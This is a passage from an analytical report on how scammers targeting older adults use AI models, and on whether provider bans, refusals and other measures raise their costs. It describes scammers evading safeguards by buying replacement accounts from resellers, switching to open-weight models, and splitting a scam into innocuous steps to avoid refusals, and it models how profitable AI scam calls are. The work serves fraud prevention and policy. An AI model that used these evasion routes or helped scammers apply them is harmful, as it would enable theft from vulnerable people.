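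"False Witness" is the most relevant to elder fraud. The scammers, probably in Cambodia, posed as law firms that could recover money lost in earlier scams. They used ChatGPT mainly to translate messages, sometimes in the style of a lawyer, and also to make fake bar association cards. They told victims they would charge nothing until they had recovered the money, then demanded a 15% "service fee" before releasing it. The FBI warned that the scam targets vulnerable people, particularly older ones.

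None of the other three operations appears to have targeted older adults specifically. OpenAI says little about who the victims were, so older adults may have been among them. The providers' reports are therefore better evidence about how scammers use AI than about how AI affects this age group.

### What happens after a ban

In all four cases, the provider closed the accounts it had linked to the operation. OpenAI also shared information about the Poipet network with other companies and the authorities, and Anthropic shared its findings on the dating apps with other AI companies. OpenAI said it had made it harder for the Poipet group to regain access, but did not explain how.

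An account ban should disrupt an operation more if it needs the model for every sentence. CallFlow needs a model to compose its replies, so closing its OpenAI account would stop its conversations until the developer found a replacement. Group-IB doesn't say whether OpenAI or ElevenLabs took any action. A compound full of workers depends less on the model, because the workers could continue with scripts and an ordinary translation program, as many did before ChatGPT. The dating-app studio falls in between. It had used Claude both to build its apps and to play the characters, so a ban stops the characters but leaves the apps, which could connect to another model.

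A ban is also less effective if the scammer never had an account with the AI provider. Someone who uses KT Smart Translation is a customer of the software company, which buys access to the models. If the AI provider can identify that company, banning it could affect many compounds at once, but otherwise its requests look like those of any translation business. The companies behind 007TG shut down in December 2025 and blamed hackers, but C4ADS could not establish the real reason.

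OpenAI wrote in 2025 that scam centres very often respond to disruption, such as losing their accounts, by starting again with a few changes. After WhatsApp removed one Cambodian operation's fake investment groups, the scammers stayed in touch with their targets and told them that a competitor had made false reports. OpenAI did not say how many operations returned to ChatGPT, or how soon.

The clearest evidence of how quickly banned users can return comes from operations unrelated to scams. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave biology researchers access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it, and he was back within days. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the traffic soon moved to a second pool. These operators may have had more money and skill than a typical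 scammer, but returning may not require skill, since the dating-app studio bought its access through similar resellers, who obtain and replace accounts in bulk. How much this weakens a ban depends on the price of a replacement account.

Other scammers may switch models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the groups the company banned were increasingly using several models at once. In a later case, which did not involve a scam, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. His subsequent status reports suggested that his colleagues had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

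Sharing information with other companies may therefore do more for victims than the ban itself. A scammer can replace an AI translation tool more easily than a hundred conversations in progress. If WhatsApp removes his phone numbers because of something OpenAI found, he loses contact with people who were about to pay. If a bank blocks his account, he can't use it to collect their money. OpenAI says it and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, have each shared information that led to further enforcement. OpenAI hasn't published what happened to the victims.

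The reports also leave out most of the information needed to judge how well monitoring works. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts it closed in the scam cases described here, or how long the groups had used ChatGPT before it noticed them. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable, not typical. Neither company estimates what share of scam operations it catches, so ten published cases could be nearly all the large groups using a model or a tiny fraction of them.

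Two figures from OpenAI suggest that a lot of scam use continues. In October 2025 it said that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times more often than they used it for scams. If "millions" means at least two million, scammers were using ChatGPT at least half a million times a month. This estimate is rough, because OpenAI didn't explain its method and can't count scam use that it fails to recognise. The ratio also understates the potential harm, because checking a message protects one person, usually the one asking, while a scammer can send a single message to thousands.

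The reports also don't show whether victims lost less money after a ban. OpenAI's information about losses comes mainly from scammers' own messages, which it can't verify, and it describes the total losses in the Poipet case as unknown. Older adults' reported losses to investment scams nearly doubled in 2025, while providers were banning scam groups, but losses might have risen even faster without the bans. A provider and a messaging company could measure the effect more directly. WhatsApp knew enough about the Poipet network to alert OpenAI, so it may be able to tell how many people the network was messaging before the ban and a month later, and whether the conversations had become shorter.

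## Do model safeguards raise a scammer's costs?

A refusal adds almost nothing to the cost of a message that a scammer writes once and sends to thousands of people. An account ban can cost him more if he needs a model to conduct every phone call, because he has to keep replacing accounts. In both cases, a safeguard can cost him at most the difference between what he earns with that model and what he could earn by his next-best method.

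### The cost of one refusal

A scammer's average profit from each person he contacts is the chance that the person pays, multiplied by the sum taken, minus the cost of the contact. If a model refuses him once, he can spread the cost of that refusal over every message he sends afterwards:

profit per message = (chance of payment × sum taken) − cost of contact − (cost of the refusal ÷ messages sent)

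Suppose a hosted model refuses to write a fake bank alert, and the scammer spends $60 worth of labour getting one elsewhere. He emails it to 100,000 people, and one in 10,000 pays him $1,000. Under these assumptions, the refusal costs him $60 and the scam brings in $10,000.

The assumed 10 cents is close to an estimate from published figures. In their spear-phishing study, Heiding and colleagues use an industry estimate of $136 for the value of a successful attack and a middle assumption that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment. In the California trial with older volunteers, 4.5% of emails drew a click. Multiplying these figures gives about 14 cents per email.

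Spam filters would cost this scammer more than the refusal does. Heiding and colleagues estimate that filters typically flag a web domain after about 100 emails and that a new domain costs about $1. The scammer would have to keep buying domains, which would add about a cent to each email, nearly 17 times the cost of the refusal.

A scammer may also keep using the same text long after the first mailing. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) notes that once a story works, scammers can reuse it on other victims and in other regions with minor changes.

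A refusal hurts the scammer more if it leaves him with a worse message. If the replacement alert persuaded a fifth fewer people, his revenue would fall from 10 cents per email to 8, a loss more than 30 times the cost of the wasted labour. But such a drop seems unlikely for a generic alert. In the German university trial, generic emails written by a person did about as well as those written by a model. A scammer can also copy a real alert from a bank.

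Personalised emails are different because the scammer needs a new one for every target. Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes to prepare one by hand. At $2.25 an hour, which they give as the average wage worldwide, that would cost about $1.28, compared with four cents for their AI system. Cutting a scammer off from every suitable model would therefore make personalised emails about 30 times as expensive to write, but a refusal by one model would not have this effect if the scammer could use another.

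### The cost of repeated bans

A scammer who uses a model to make phone calls needs it for every call, so he can't spread the cost of a ban over unlimited victims. Suppose a provider closes his account after every 200 calls, and each replacement costs him $20, including his time. The bans would then cost him 10 cents per call, or $1 an hour if he makes ten calls an hour.

Bans at the assumed rate would add ten cents to an AI phone call, raising its cost by about a quarter. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a calling system from commercial services and tested it on 240 volunteers, who played employees of an invented company. A scam call lasted just under two minutes on average and cost 39 cents, about 72% of which went to ElevenLabs for the voice. The strongest warning to volunteers more than doubled the cost of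 each successful call, from 50 cents with no warning to $1.16.

Another estimate from the same year is less useful. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, had AI agents carry out scams on real websites while a researcher on the phone played a gullible victim. They put the average cost of a successful scam at under 75 cents, and that of a bank transfer at $2.51. These figures exclude failed attempts. The bank transfer worked once in five tries, so if the failures cost as much as the success, each successful transfer would cost about $12.50. Even that includes only the AI model's fees, and a real victim would be harder to persuade.

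Whether $1 an hour would deter a scammer depends on what the scammer earns. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, estimated this from a survey in which 4,100 American adults heard or read scam calls and said whether they would comply. A human caller paid American wages would lose the scammer $27 an hour. Three of the six AI services they tested would also lose money, while the other three, from ElevenLabs, Google (Gemini) and Sesame, would make $1 to $3 an hour.

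The researchers also estimated that building the system would take an engineer 260 hours and cost $16,120. A single phone line, calling day and night, would take 226 to 655 days to earn that back. A criminal can earn it back sooner by running many lines at the same time, because he builds the system only once. CallFlow, the criminal calling tool that Group-IB found, can make 30 calls at a time by default.

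| Voice service | Profit per hour, one line | Profit after $1 an hour in bans | Days to recover $16,120, one line | Days with 30 lines | Days with 30 lines and bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $2.97 | $1.97 | 226 | 8 | 11 |
| Gemini | $2.38 | $1.38 | 282 | 9 | 16 |
| Sesame | $1.03 | $0.03 | 655 | 22 | About 880 |

The hourly profits follow from the published recovery times. The last two columns assume that every line earns as much as the first and that people answer at any hour of the day or night. If the criminal called for only ten hours a day, all the recovery times would be 2.4 times as long, but with ElevenLabs and 30 lines, recovery would still take less than four weeks.

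With more lines, a criminal recovers the building cost sooner, but bans cost just as much per call. Thirty lines make 300 calls an hour, so an account that lasts for 200 calls would last 40 minutes. The criminal would need 36 accounts a day, which would cost $720. That would take nearly all of the profit from using Sesame, but only a third of the profit from using ElevenLabs.

A provider could make the ElevenLabs caller unprofitable by banning him after every 67 calls instead of every 200. But if a replacement account cost $2 instead of $20, the provider would have to ban him after every six or seven calls, which may be too few to detect the scam. Making new accounts harder to get is therefore worth as much as detecting scams faster. Accounts may already be cheap for criminals who use bulk resellers, as the dating-app studio did.

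A criminal starting today would probably spend less than the $16,120. Fang and colleagues needed only 1,051 lines of code for their agent. In the Financial Times' *Voice phishing is AI fraud in real time*, an AI researcher writes that building a convincing phone system used to be laborious because it meant linking several separate tools, but no longer is. Criminals can also buy a finished product, such as ATHR, for $4,000 plus a commission. As the initial cost falls, recurring costs, such as those from bans, become a larger share of what a criminal must recover to make a profit.

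### Are American wages the right comparison?

Scams that use human callers may do better than the estimated loss of $27 an hour, because many of the people who scam older Americans work in countries where pay is far lower. Trafficking victims in scam compounds may earn nothing, though their captors have to house and guard them.

The voice study's figures suggest how much a caller's wage affects profit. Heiding and colleagues used the average American wage of $34.55 an hour in their spear-phishing study. If the voice study used the same wage, a human caller who loses $27 an hour would be bringing in about $7.50 an hour before wages. A gang that paid him $2 an hour would make about $5.50 an hour, nearly twice as much as the best AI service.

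Heiding accepts this point for phone calls. In an online comment, he wrote that a worker in the Philippines earning perhaps $2 an hour would still be more profitable than AI voice models, though he expects that to change in the coming years. For email, he disagrees, citing the spear-phishing study, which found AI more profitable even than workers in poorer countries. The table gives that study's estimates of profit per hour of work, after subtracting what the scammer could have earned in an ordinary job.

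| Who prepares the email | At the US wage ($34.55) | At the global average wage ($2.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, ordinary spam | −$33.10 | −$0.80 |
| Human expert | −$31.10 | $1.20 |
| AI, checked by a person | $7.40 | $39.70 |
| AI alone | $65.70 | $98.00 |

These figures use the middle assumption about how many clicks lead to a payment. At the global wage, AI alone makes more than 80 times as much as the human expert, so low pay doesn't seem to make the human competitive.

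However, the comparison overstates the expert's time. The calculation uses 30 minutes for every recipient, but in the trial the experts sent the same email to their whole group of 24 people. If 30 minutes was enough to write that email, the expert spent about 1.25 minutes per recipient, close to the study's figure for the AI system. The expert's profit at the global wage would then be about $80 an hour instead of $1.20.

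Heiding's reply therefore holds for emails that someone has to write separately for each target. It is much weaker for a message that suits thousands of people, such as a fake bank alert, because one low-paid writer can produce it in an afternoon.

The profit estimates are also too high for scams on older people. They assume the 54% click rate found among students and university affiliates, and they leave out the work of turning a click into money, as the researchers acknowledge. Under the middle assumption, a scammer paid at the global wage would recover the $16,120 cost of building an AI email system after targeting 9,878 people. With the 4.5% click rate from the California trial, the scammer would need to target about 290,000, though personalised emails might get more clicks.

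The cost gap between AI and cheap labour is closing for phone calls. ElevenLabs' share of the 2024 calling system's costs works out at about 15 cents per minute. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), which used an ElevenLabs agent to examine students, gives a price of 8 cents per minute beyond the monthly subscription. At that price, an hour of continuous conversation costs $4.80, still more than twice the $2 hourly wage.

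But a human caller is paid even while the phone rings, and in the Chicago experiment, about two-thirds of the older participants never spoke to an agent. If the gang pays for AI only when someone answers, AI at 8 cents per minute is cheaper than a $2-an-hour worker who spends less than 25 minutes of each hour in conversation. This comparison leaves out phone charges, and the AI may be less persuasive.

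Honest businesses have a similar problem. *The Economics of Replacing Call Center Workers With AIs* describes a start-up that uses AI to book appointments for clinics and charges barely more than its costs. The writer had expected a person to cost much more per hour than a computer.

Banning a gang's AI calling system may cost the gang little or nothing if it already has cheap callers who speak good English, because they can take over. A ban would hurt more if the gang had no such callers or wanted to make more calls than its staff could handle.

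The estimated AI profits are also sensitive to how much victims pay. If an AI caller brings in about the same $7.50 an hour as a human, a 14% fall in payments would eliminate Sesame's profit, and a 40% fall would eliminate ElevenLabs's. Survey participants only imagined what they would do, and the 16.5% whom the researchers counted as complying include people who were unsure. The true compliance rate could easily differ by more than these margins, in either direction. This uncertainty affects the result more than the assumed cost of bans does.

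### Can open-weight models replace hosted ones?

A banned scammer's next-best way to write messages is often another model. If an open-weight model works as well for him, the ban only delays him until he switches.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) judges open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as the internet. To show a marginal risk, a researcher has to describe the existing danger and defences, then show what the open-weight model changes. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to a 2023 paper on spear phishing with language models. They found that it described some of the existing danger but said little about defences such as email filters, and did not examine whether open-weight models help criminals get past those filters. They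 add that this doesn't make the 2023 paper's analysis wrong, since it had not set out to answer that question.

The marginal risk of open-weight models depends on how strict hosted models are. In 2025, mainstream chatbots would write phishing emails after mild persuasion, so an open-weight model added little to what a scammer could already get. If every hosted model refused reliably, open-weight models would become the main source of such text, and their marginal risk would rise.

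How much a scammer loses by switching to an open-weight model depends partly on how good those models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best ones have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

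Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers of open-weight models prepare them more closely for the public tests. If so, the longer figure is the better guide.

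None of these tests measures how well a model deceives people, but even a ten-month gap shouldn't matter much for most scam messages. The models in the email trials and in CallFlow date from 2025 or earlier, and some were small open-weight models. A criminal who lost access to a hosted model today could probably find an open-weight one at least as capable as those.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* also distinguishes the gap between release dates from the time a particular person needs to find a substitute, which can be much shorter or longer. A scam compound with its own software team might need only days, while someone who knows only how to open a chatbot might never switch.

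The spear-phishing study shows how easily someone with technical skill can switch models. Heiding and colleagues built their system to work with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. They chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the emails because they judged its writing the best, so switching would have meant some loss of quality in 2024. They also caution that downloading an open-weight model isn't enough to automate phishing thousands of people. A criminal still needs software to find targets, send emails and track replies. But he needs most of that software with a hosted model too, and he doesn't have to rebuild it when he changes models.

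There is less evidence about voice. Estimates of a gap between open-weight and closed models cover general ability or cyber skills, not speech. When Figueiredo and colleagues built their calling system in 2024, free programs could already handle speech on a user's own computer, and open-weight language models were available. They chose commercial services for both jobs because a phone call needs good answers and a natural voice with very little delay. Even so, their system took up to about two seconds to reply in most calls, and volunteers complained about the pauses.

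A slower or cruder open-weight voice could therefore cost a scammer more money than a slightly worse email would. Voice companies could then raise his costs more than makers of text models can. But open-weight voice models have had two years to improve since then. The voice also may not need to be perfect, since in the voice study, how persuasive a caller seemed predicted compliance better than how human he sounded. Testing current open-weight and hosted voice models in the same scam calls would show how much a scammer loses by switching to an open-weight model.

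### When each part of a scam looks harmless

The other main reason to doubt that refusals work is that breaking a scam into smaller steps can get past them, according to research on an AI system called ScamAgent, as reported in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026).

A model can't infer from one innocent request how someone will combine the answers. In the spear-phishing study, the models never refused to gather public information about the participants. Recruiters and journalists look people up too, so a model that refused every such request would mostly frustrate honest users.

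Splitting up the work takes time, but the scammer can spread that time over all his later messages. If splitting the work tripled the cost of the refusal in the bank alert example, from $60 to $180, the cost per email would rise from 0.06 to 0.18 cents. He would still make nearly 9 cents per email after paying for web domains.

The purpose of a live call is harder to hide because the model handles the whole conversation. If the model detected a scam in one call in five and hung up, and takings fell by a fifth, a line that brought in $7.50 an hour would lose $1.50 an hour. That is more than the assumed cost of bans and, unlike a ban, wouldn't require the provider to find the account first.

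In Squire's furniture test, some models carried on after recognising a possible scam. Training them to stop in such cases looks more promising than training them to refuse short pieces of text. It would affect few honest callers, because they rarely claim to be from a bank and ask someone to move their savings. A scammer could still switch to an open-weight model if its voice and speed were good enough.

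### The case that friction works

The scammer in the bank alert example sends 100,000 emails, but safeguards look more effective against someone working on a smaller scale. If the same refusal cost $60 to someone planning to send only 500 emails, that would add 12 cents per email, more than the 10 cents each one brings in. Including a cent per email for web domains, he would need to send about 670 emails to break even.

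Many small offenders may also give up before they make any such calculation. A refusal might make them worry that the provider has noticed them, and they may not know that open-weight models exist. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removing an open-weight model from hosting websites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

Many phishers may also earn barely enough to keep going. Heiding and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which phishing was so unprofitable that only people with a strong taste for risk would do it. They estimate that ordinary spam loses money at American wages and, at the global wage, makes money only if an unusually high share of clicks lead to payment. A small extra cost could matter to people with such thin margins.

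But deterring small offenders may prevent few frauds. At one payment per 10,000 emails, a person who sends 500 has a one in 20 chance of taking any money. A safeguard would have to deter 20 such people to save one victim. The exception is someone who knows his victim, such as a carer or a relative, and needs only one convincing letter. He is much more likely to succeed, but he also has more reason to persist after a refusal, and he could write the letter himself.

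A better argument for safeguards is that professional criminals keep using hosted models despite the bans, so they would probably be worse off without them. Suppose losing ChatGPT made every worker in a scam compound 5% slower. The 300-person division that Gressel and colleagues mapped had about 260 people making contact and building trust, so it would need about 14 more to hold the same number of conversations. The extra workers would be a real cost, though a compound might get them by trafficking more people.

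Criminals also pay this cost again whenever they return to a hosted model and lose another account. Providers could raise it further by detecting scam accounts sooner, sharing what they know, and making replacement accounts more expensive. This would probably work best against live AI callers, which earn little per hour.

Bans that added 10 cents to the cost of each contact would hurt investment scams, the type that costs older adults the most, much less than scams that bring in little per contact. Older adults who reported investment scams to the FBI in 2025 lost an average of about $208,000. If only one in every 50,000 strangers whom a scam compound contacted lost that much, the compound would bring in an average of more than $4 per contact, and the added 10 cents would take less than 3% of that revenue.

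## What reduces losses outside the AI model?

Model safeguards can raise a scammer's costs, but stopping the payment denies him all the money, whether a person or a model wrote the messages. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team froze half the money at risk in the cases it handled for older victims, but those cases covered less than 1% of the losses older adults reported.

### Blocking calls, messages and advertisements

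In the Chicago experiment, just over half of the older people who spoke to the fake agency's callers went along with the story. If a filter had blocked a third of the conversations, and the callers hadn't tried again, about 35 fewer people would have believed them. Real scammers try again, often from a new number, so a filter would probably protect fewer people than that.

Scammers can also make a false number appear on the victim's screen, which is called spoofing. *Testimony of Paul Benda* (Benda, 2026), given to the Senate for the American Bankers Association, reports that two large American banks found that 40% of calls that appeared to come from their numbers were spoofed. It also cites a survey of 14 large banks, which identified an average of 26,196 bank-impersonation scams each in 2025, up 150% in a year. Scams that arrived through phone networks rose 124%. Banks want phone and technology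 companies to do more, and some of the increase may come from banks looking harder for scams, but nothing in the survey suggests that existing filters are containing the problem.

Fake advertisements and profiles stay up for a long time. In the same survey, social media companies took nearly two weeks on average to remove content that impersonated a bank, and ignored more than a fifth of requests. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), one large platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts after British banks shared information with it. Scammers can post replacements, so the number of victims may have fallen by much less than 30%.

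Some phones, including Google's Pixel, can analyse a call as it happens and warn the user that it sounds like a scam. The 2024 test of an AI calling system suggests that warnings can work. The strongest one more than doubled the cost of each successful scam, which implies that it cut the success rate by more than half. But the volunteers in that test were only playing a role, and someone who believes that a grandchild is in jail may ignore a message on the screen.

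### Slowing down the payment

Under the UK's Banking Protocol, banks train branch staff to recognise a customer who may be paying a scammer and to call the police. Staff made 12,034 emergency calls under the scheme in 2025, which UK Finance says prevented the theft of £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call. In one case, police arrested roofers who had followed two customers to the bank and waited outside for a second payment of £15,000.

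The £58.8 million probably includes some money that customers later lost, because a scammer can send the victim to another branch the next day. Benda points out that scammers also coach victims to lie about what the money is for and to distrust bank staff.

A bank can also delay an electronic payment while it checks for fraud. American banks have asked Congress for clear authority to intervene when they suspect exploitation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Foundation testifies on protecting older Americans from financial exploitation* (2026). The main drawback is that honest customers' payments are delayed too. In *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2026) supports short holds but wants banks to give the customer a decision by the end of the next business day.

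A delay is more useful if someone uses it to talk to the victim. Since 2018, American brokers have had to ask customers to name a trusted contact, someone the firm may call if it suspects exploitation. Calling that person counters the fake "gag order" in a grandparent scam. It should help less in a romance or investment scam, where the victim may have trusted the scammer for months and may not believe a worried relative.

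Counts of blocked payments don't measure how much delays reduce losses, since a victim may pay another way. A better test would compare similar customers at banks that introduced delays at different times, and follow their losses across all their accounts. Customer surveys can't replace this test. In a poll that Benda cites, 96% of people who had received a fraud alert found it valuable, but that doesn't show that alerts prevent fraud.

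Cryptocurrency kiosks take cash and send cryptocurrency to an address the user enters, which in a scam belongs to the criminal. In 2025, older adults made 6,188 complaints to the FBI involving kiosks, with losses of $257 million, or roughly $41,600 per complaint. Their losses were about two-thirds of all reported kiosk losses. California bars kiosk operators from accepting more than $1,000 a day from a customer. Under that limit, someone would need six weeks to lose $41,600 through one operator's machines, which gives relatives time to notice. The victim could still use several operators or switch to a bank transfer. Even if limits ended kiosk fraud and nobody switched to another payment method, older adults' total reported losses would fall by only about 3%.

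### Freezing money that has already gone

The FBI's Recovery Asset Team tries to stop money after the victim has sent it. When someone reports a fraudulent transfer, the team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account before the criminals can empty it. If the money has already gone to another bank, the team contacts that bank too. In 2025, the team took on 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at risk, or 58%.

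Only 642 of those cases involved victims aged 60 or over, out of more than 201,000 complaints from that age group. The team froze $32.9 million of the $65.4 million these victims had lost. More than half of the cases were tech support scams or account takeovers, which victims often notice quickly. Just 64 were investment scams, though older adults filed nearly 17,000 complaints about them. Victims of investment scams may not discover the fraud for months. Cryptocurrency investment scams accounted for 78% of older adults' investment losses.

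Winters wants a better reporting system so that more cases reach the team in time. There seems to be plenty of room for improvement, since older adults reported losing about $3.3 billion in complaints that did not mention cryptocurrency. If the team learned of a tenth of those losses quickly enough and froze half of that money, it would freeze about $166 million, five times what it froze for older victims in 2025. Its success rate might fall as it took on harder cases, and victims may not get back all the money it freezes.

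A freeze can also protect people other than the person who reported the fraud. In March 2025 an older adult in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fake title company while buying a property. The team had the account frozen and found that other victims had paid into it. The account's owner was also a scam victim, and the criminals had told the owner to send $1 million to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the city's bank recalled it.

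### Warning victims while the scam is under way

The FBI launched Operation Level Up in January 2024, with help from the Secret Service, to find people caught in ongoing cryptocurrency investment scams and warn them that they are being scammed. In 2025 it notified 3,780 people, and 78% of them had not known they were being scammed. One was about to cash out $750,000 from a retirement account, and another was selling her house to invest $500,000. The FBI referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention.

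The FBI estimates that its warnings saved victims $226 million in 2025, about $60,000 each. This depends on a guess about how much more they would have sent. Some would have run out of money or become suspicious without a warning, while others might have borrowed more than expected. Agents reach some victims sooner than others for reasons unrelated to the victim, so the FBI could test its estimate by comparing how much similar victims had lost by the time they were warned. But it is believable that the warnings prevented losses, since most of the people the FBI contacted still believed in the investment.

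The operation is small compared with the fraud. In 2025, the FBI received roughly 16 complaints about cryptocurrency investment scams for every person it warned, and reported losses to those scams still rose 25%. The FBI doesn't say how many of the people it warned were older adults, whose reported losses were the largest of any age group.

AI may make such warnings harder to believe. According to Benda, the FBI reported in July 2026 that criminals were using AI-generated videos of its senior staff to send people who had already been defrauded to a fake reporting website. Victims now have good reason to doubt a genuine call from an agent. The FBI could reduce this problem by asking people to look up a field office's number themselves and call back.

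### Arresting the scammers

American and Indian police made about 175 arrests in joint operations against call centres in 2025. One, in Noida, closed a network that the FBI links to more than 600 American victims and $48.7 million in losses. Another, in San Diego, targeted a group suspected of taking more than $40 million from over 500 people.

Complaints about tech support and government impersonation scams, the two types most associated with these call centres, nevertheless rose 50% in 2025, to about 80,000. They might have risen faster without the arrests. Other groups may also have quickly taken over the work, since call-centre staff are easy to replace.

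The UK's banks fund their own police unit, which UK Finance says saved £273 million in 2025, up from £64.9 million in 2024. The 2025 figure is more than a quarter of the total savings UK Finance reports for the unit since 2004. A few unusually large cases could explain the jump, so 2025 is a poor guide to what the unit prevents in a normal year.

### The UK's reimbursement rule

Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to repay most people tricked into making a bank transfer to a scammer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, so receiving banks have a new reason to look for customers who are collecting money for criminals.

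The main evidence comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned to assess its own rule. "APP" stands for authorised push payment, the industry's term for these transfers. The banks' figures seem to contradict the evaluation, since UK Finance reported that transfer scam losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million (Seers, Reuters).

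| Measure of transfer scams | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly value, by date of the scam (Frontier Economics) | 2023 average | 21% lower in the rule's first year |
| Scam payments per month (Frontier Economics) | About 40,000 in 2023 | About 35,000 |
| Share of losses repaid (Frontier Economics) | 54% | 65% |
| Losses in claims closed that year (UK Finance) | About £484 million in 2024 | £576 million in 2025 |

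Much of the contradiction comes from timing. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays, so an investment scam from early 2024 may appear in UK Finance's figures for 2025. Investment scam losses rose 40% in those figures, to £221.5 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. Frontier Economics says the two datasets agree once it uses the same dates and leaves out investment scams.

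But investment scams are also the weak point in Frontier Economics' estimate. The firm collected its data in December 2025, when some victims from the rule's first year had not yet realised they had been scammed or had not yet reported it. The missing claims make the fall in losses look larger than it was. Late claims worth a third of the banks' 2025 investment scam losses would cancel the estimated reduction of £73 million a year.

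Losses were also falling before the rule began. They were 18% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*. That drop is nearly as large as the 21% fall Frontier Economics found after the rule began, though the two figures come from different data. Banks had known the details of the rule since December 2023 and may have prepared early. UK Finance credited the 20% drop in cases in 2024 to better detection technology and public awareness, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. A change in the law in October 2024 also let banks hold suspicious payments for longer.

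Frontier Economics relies partly on the finding that firms with the highest fraud rates before the rule improved the most. Having to pay could have changed their behaviour, but firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year anyway. Better evidence comes from surveys and interviews, in which many firms said the rule was an important reason for strengthening their controls.

The rule probably reduced some kinds of scam, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The PSR attributes the whole £73 million to its policy, while Frontier Economics says it could not separate the rule's effect from other causes. The true effect could also be larger, because fraud might have grown without the rule. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, recorded 62% more scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025.

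The rule more clearly helped victims get their money back. Firms repaid 88% of the losses it covered in its first 18 months, or £316 million, according to PSR (2026). They rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had been careless. Frontier Economics found no evidence for the concern that reimbursement makes customers take less care, but only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and it couldn't have made the rest less careful.

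Scammers may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. The consumer group Which? (2026) points to a sharp increase in scams using international transfers and transfers within the same bank, neither of which is covered. The rule also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. That exclusion would matter a great deal in the United States, where complaints mentioning cryptocurrency account for 57% of older adults' reported losses. The £85,000 limit would matter too, since older victims of investment scams there lose well over that on average.

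### Australia's wider duties

Australia spreads responsibility for scams beyond banks. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, requires companies in designated sectors to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The government chose banks, phone companies and digital platforms as the first sectors. Companies that don't meet these duties can be fined more than A$50 million, and victims can seek compensation from them. Repayment isn't automatic, unlike in the UK, where it usually is.

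Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre put losses at A$3.1 billion in 2022, A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. This is a larger fall than the UK's, and it happened before the law passed. Companies may have acted in anticipation of the law, but the centre also opened in July 2023, and banks and phone companies were already introducing new checks. The law's duties bind a company only once the government has designated its sector, so losses in 2025 aren't evidence of whether the law works either.

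British banks want something closer to the Australian approach. UK Finance says 66% of transfer scams begin online and another 17% through phone networks, yet only banks have to repay victims. Banks would save money by sharing that cost, but their argument is sound, because a platform that earns money from a fake advertisement has little financial reason to remove it quickly.

### What American law says about AI in scams

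Fraud is illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (Ferraro, 2026) explains that the United States has no national law on deepfakes, meaning realistic fake media made with AI, so regulators rely on older laws. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers now generally need the recipient's consent to use such a voice in an automated call. The ruling gives state attorneys general another way to sue, but robocall rules are unlikely to deter criminals who already risk prison for fraud. The ruling may have more effect on the phone companies and calling services that carry the calls.

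An FTC rule against impersonating a business or government agency took effect in April 2024. The FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, which would cover a scammer who clones a grandchild's voice.

The Senate Special Committee on Aging held a hearing on AI and fraud on 29 July 2026. LeadingAge (2026), an association of service providers for older people, lists several related bills. Winters's testimony and Schoeff's *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud* (2026) mention others. The House passed the GUARD Act on 15 September, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bill to Give Local Police More Tools* (2026).

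| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Let police use federal grants to investigate elder fraud | Passed the House, September 2026 |
| Bill sponsored by Ann Wagner | Confirm that mutual funds may delay a sale if they suspect exploitation | Passed the House 414–2, June 2026 |
| STOP Act | Let banks place short holds on suspicious payments | Passed a House committee 51–0 |
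| SCAM Act | Make online platforms do more to stop scam advertisements | Introduced, February 2026 |
| ReportScams.gov Act | Create one website for reporting scams | Introduced, June 2026 |
| Aging with AI Act | Fund research on how AI affects older people | Introduced, June 2026 |
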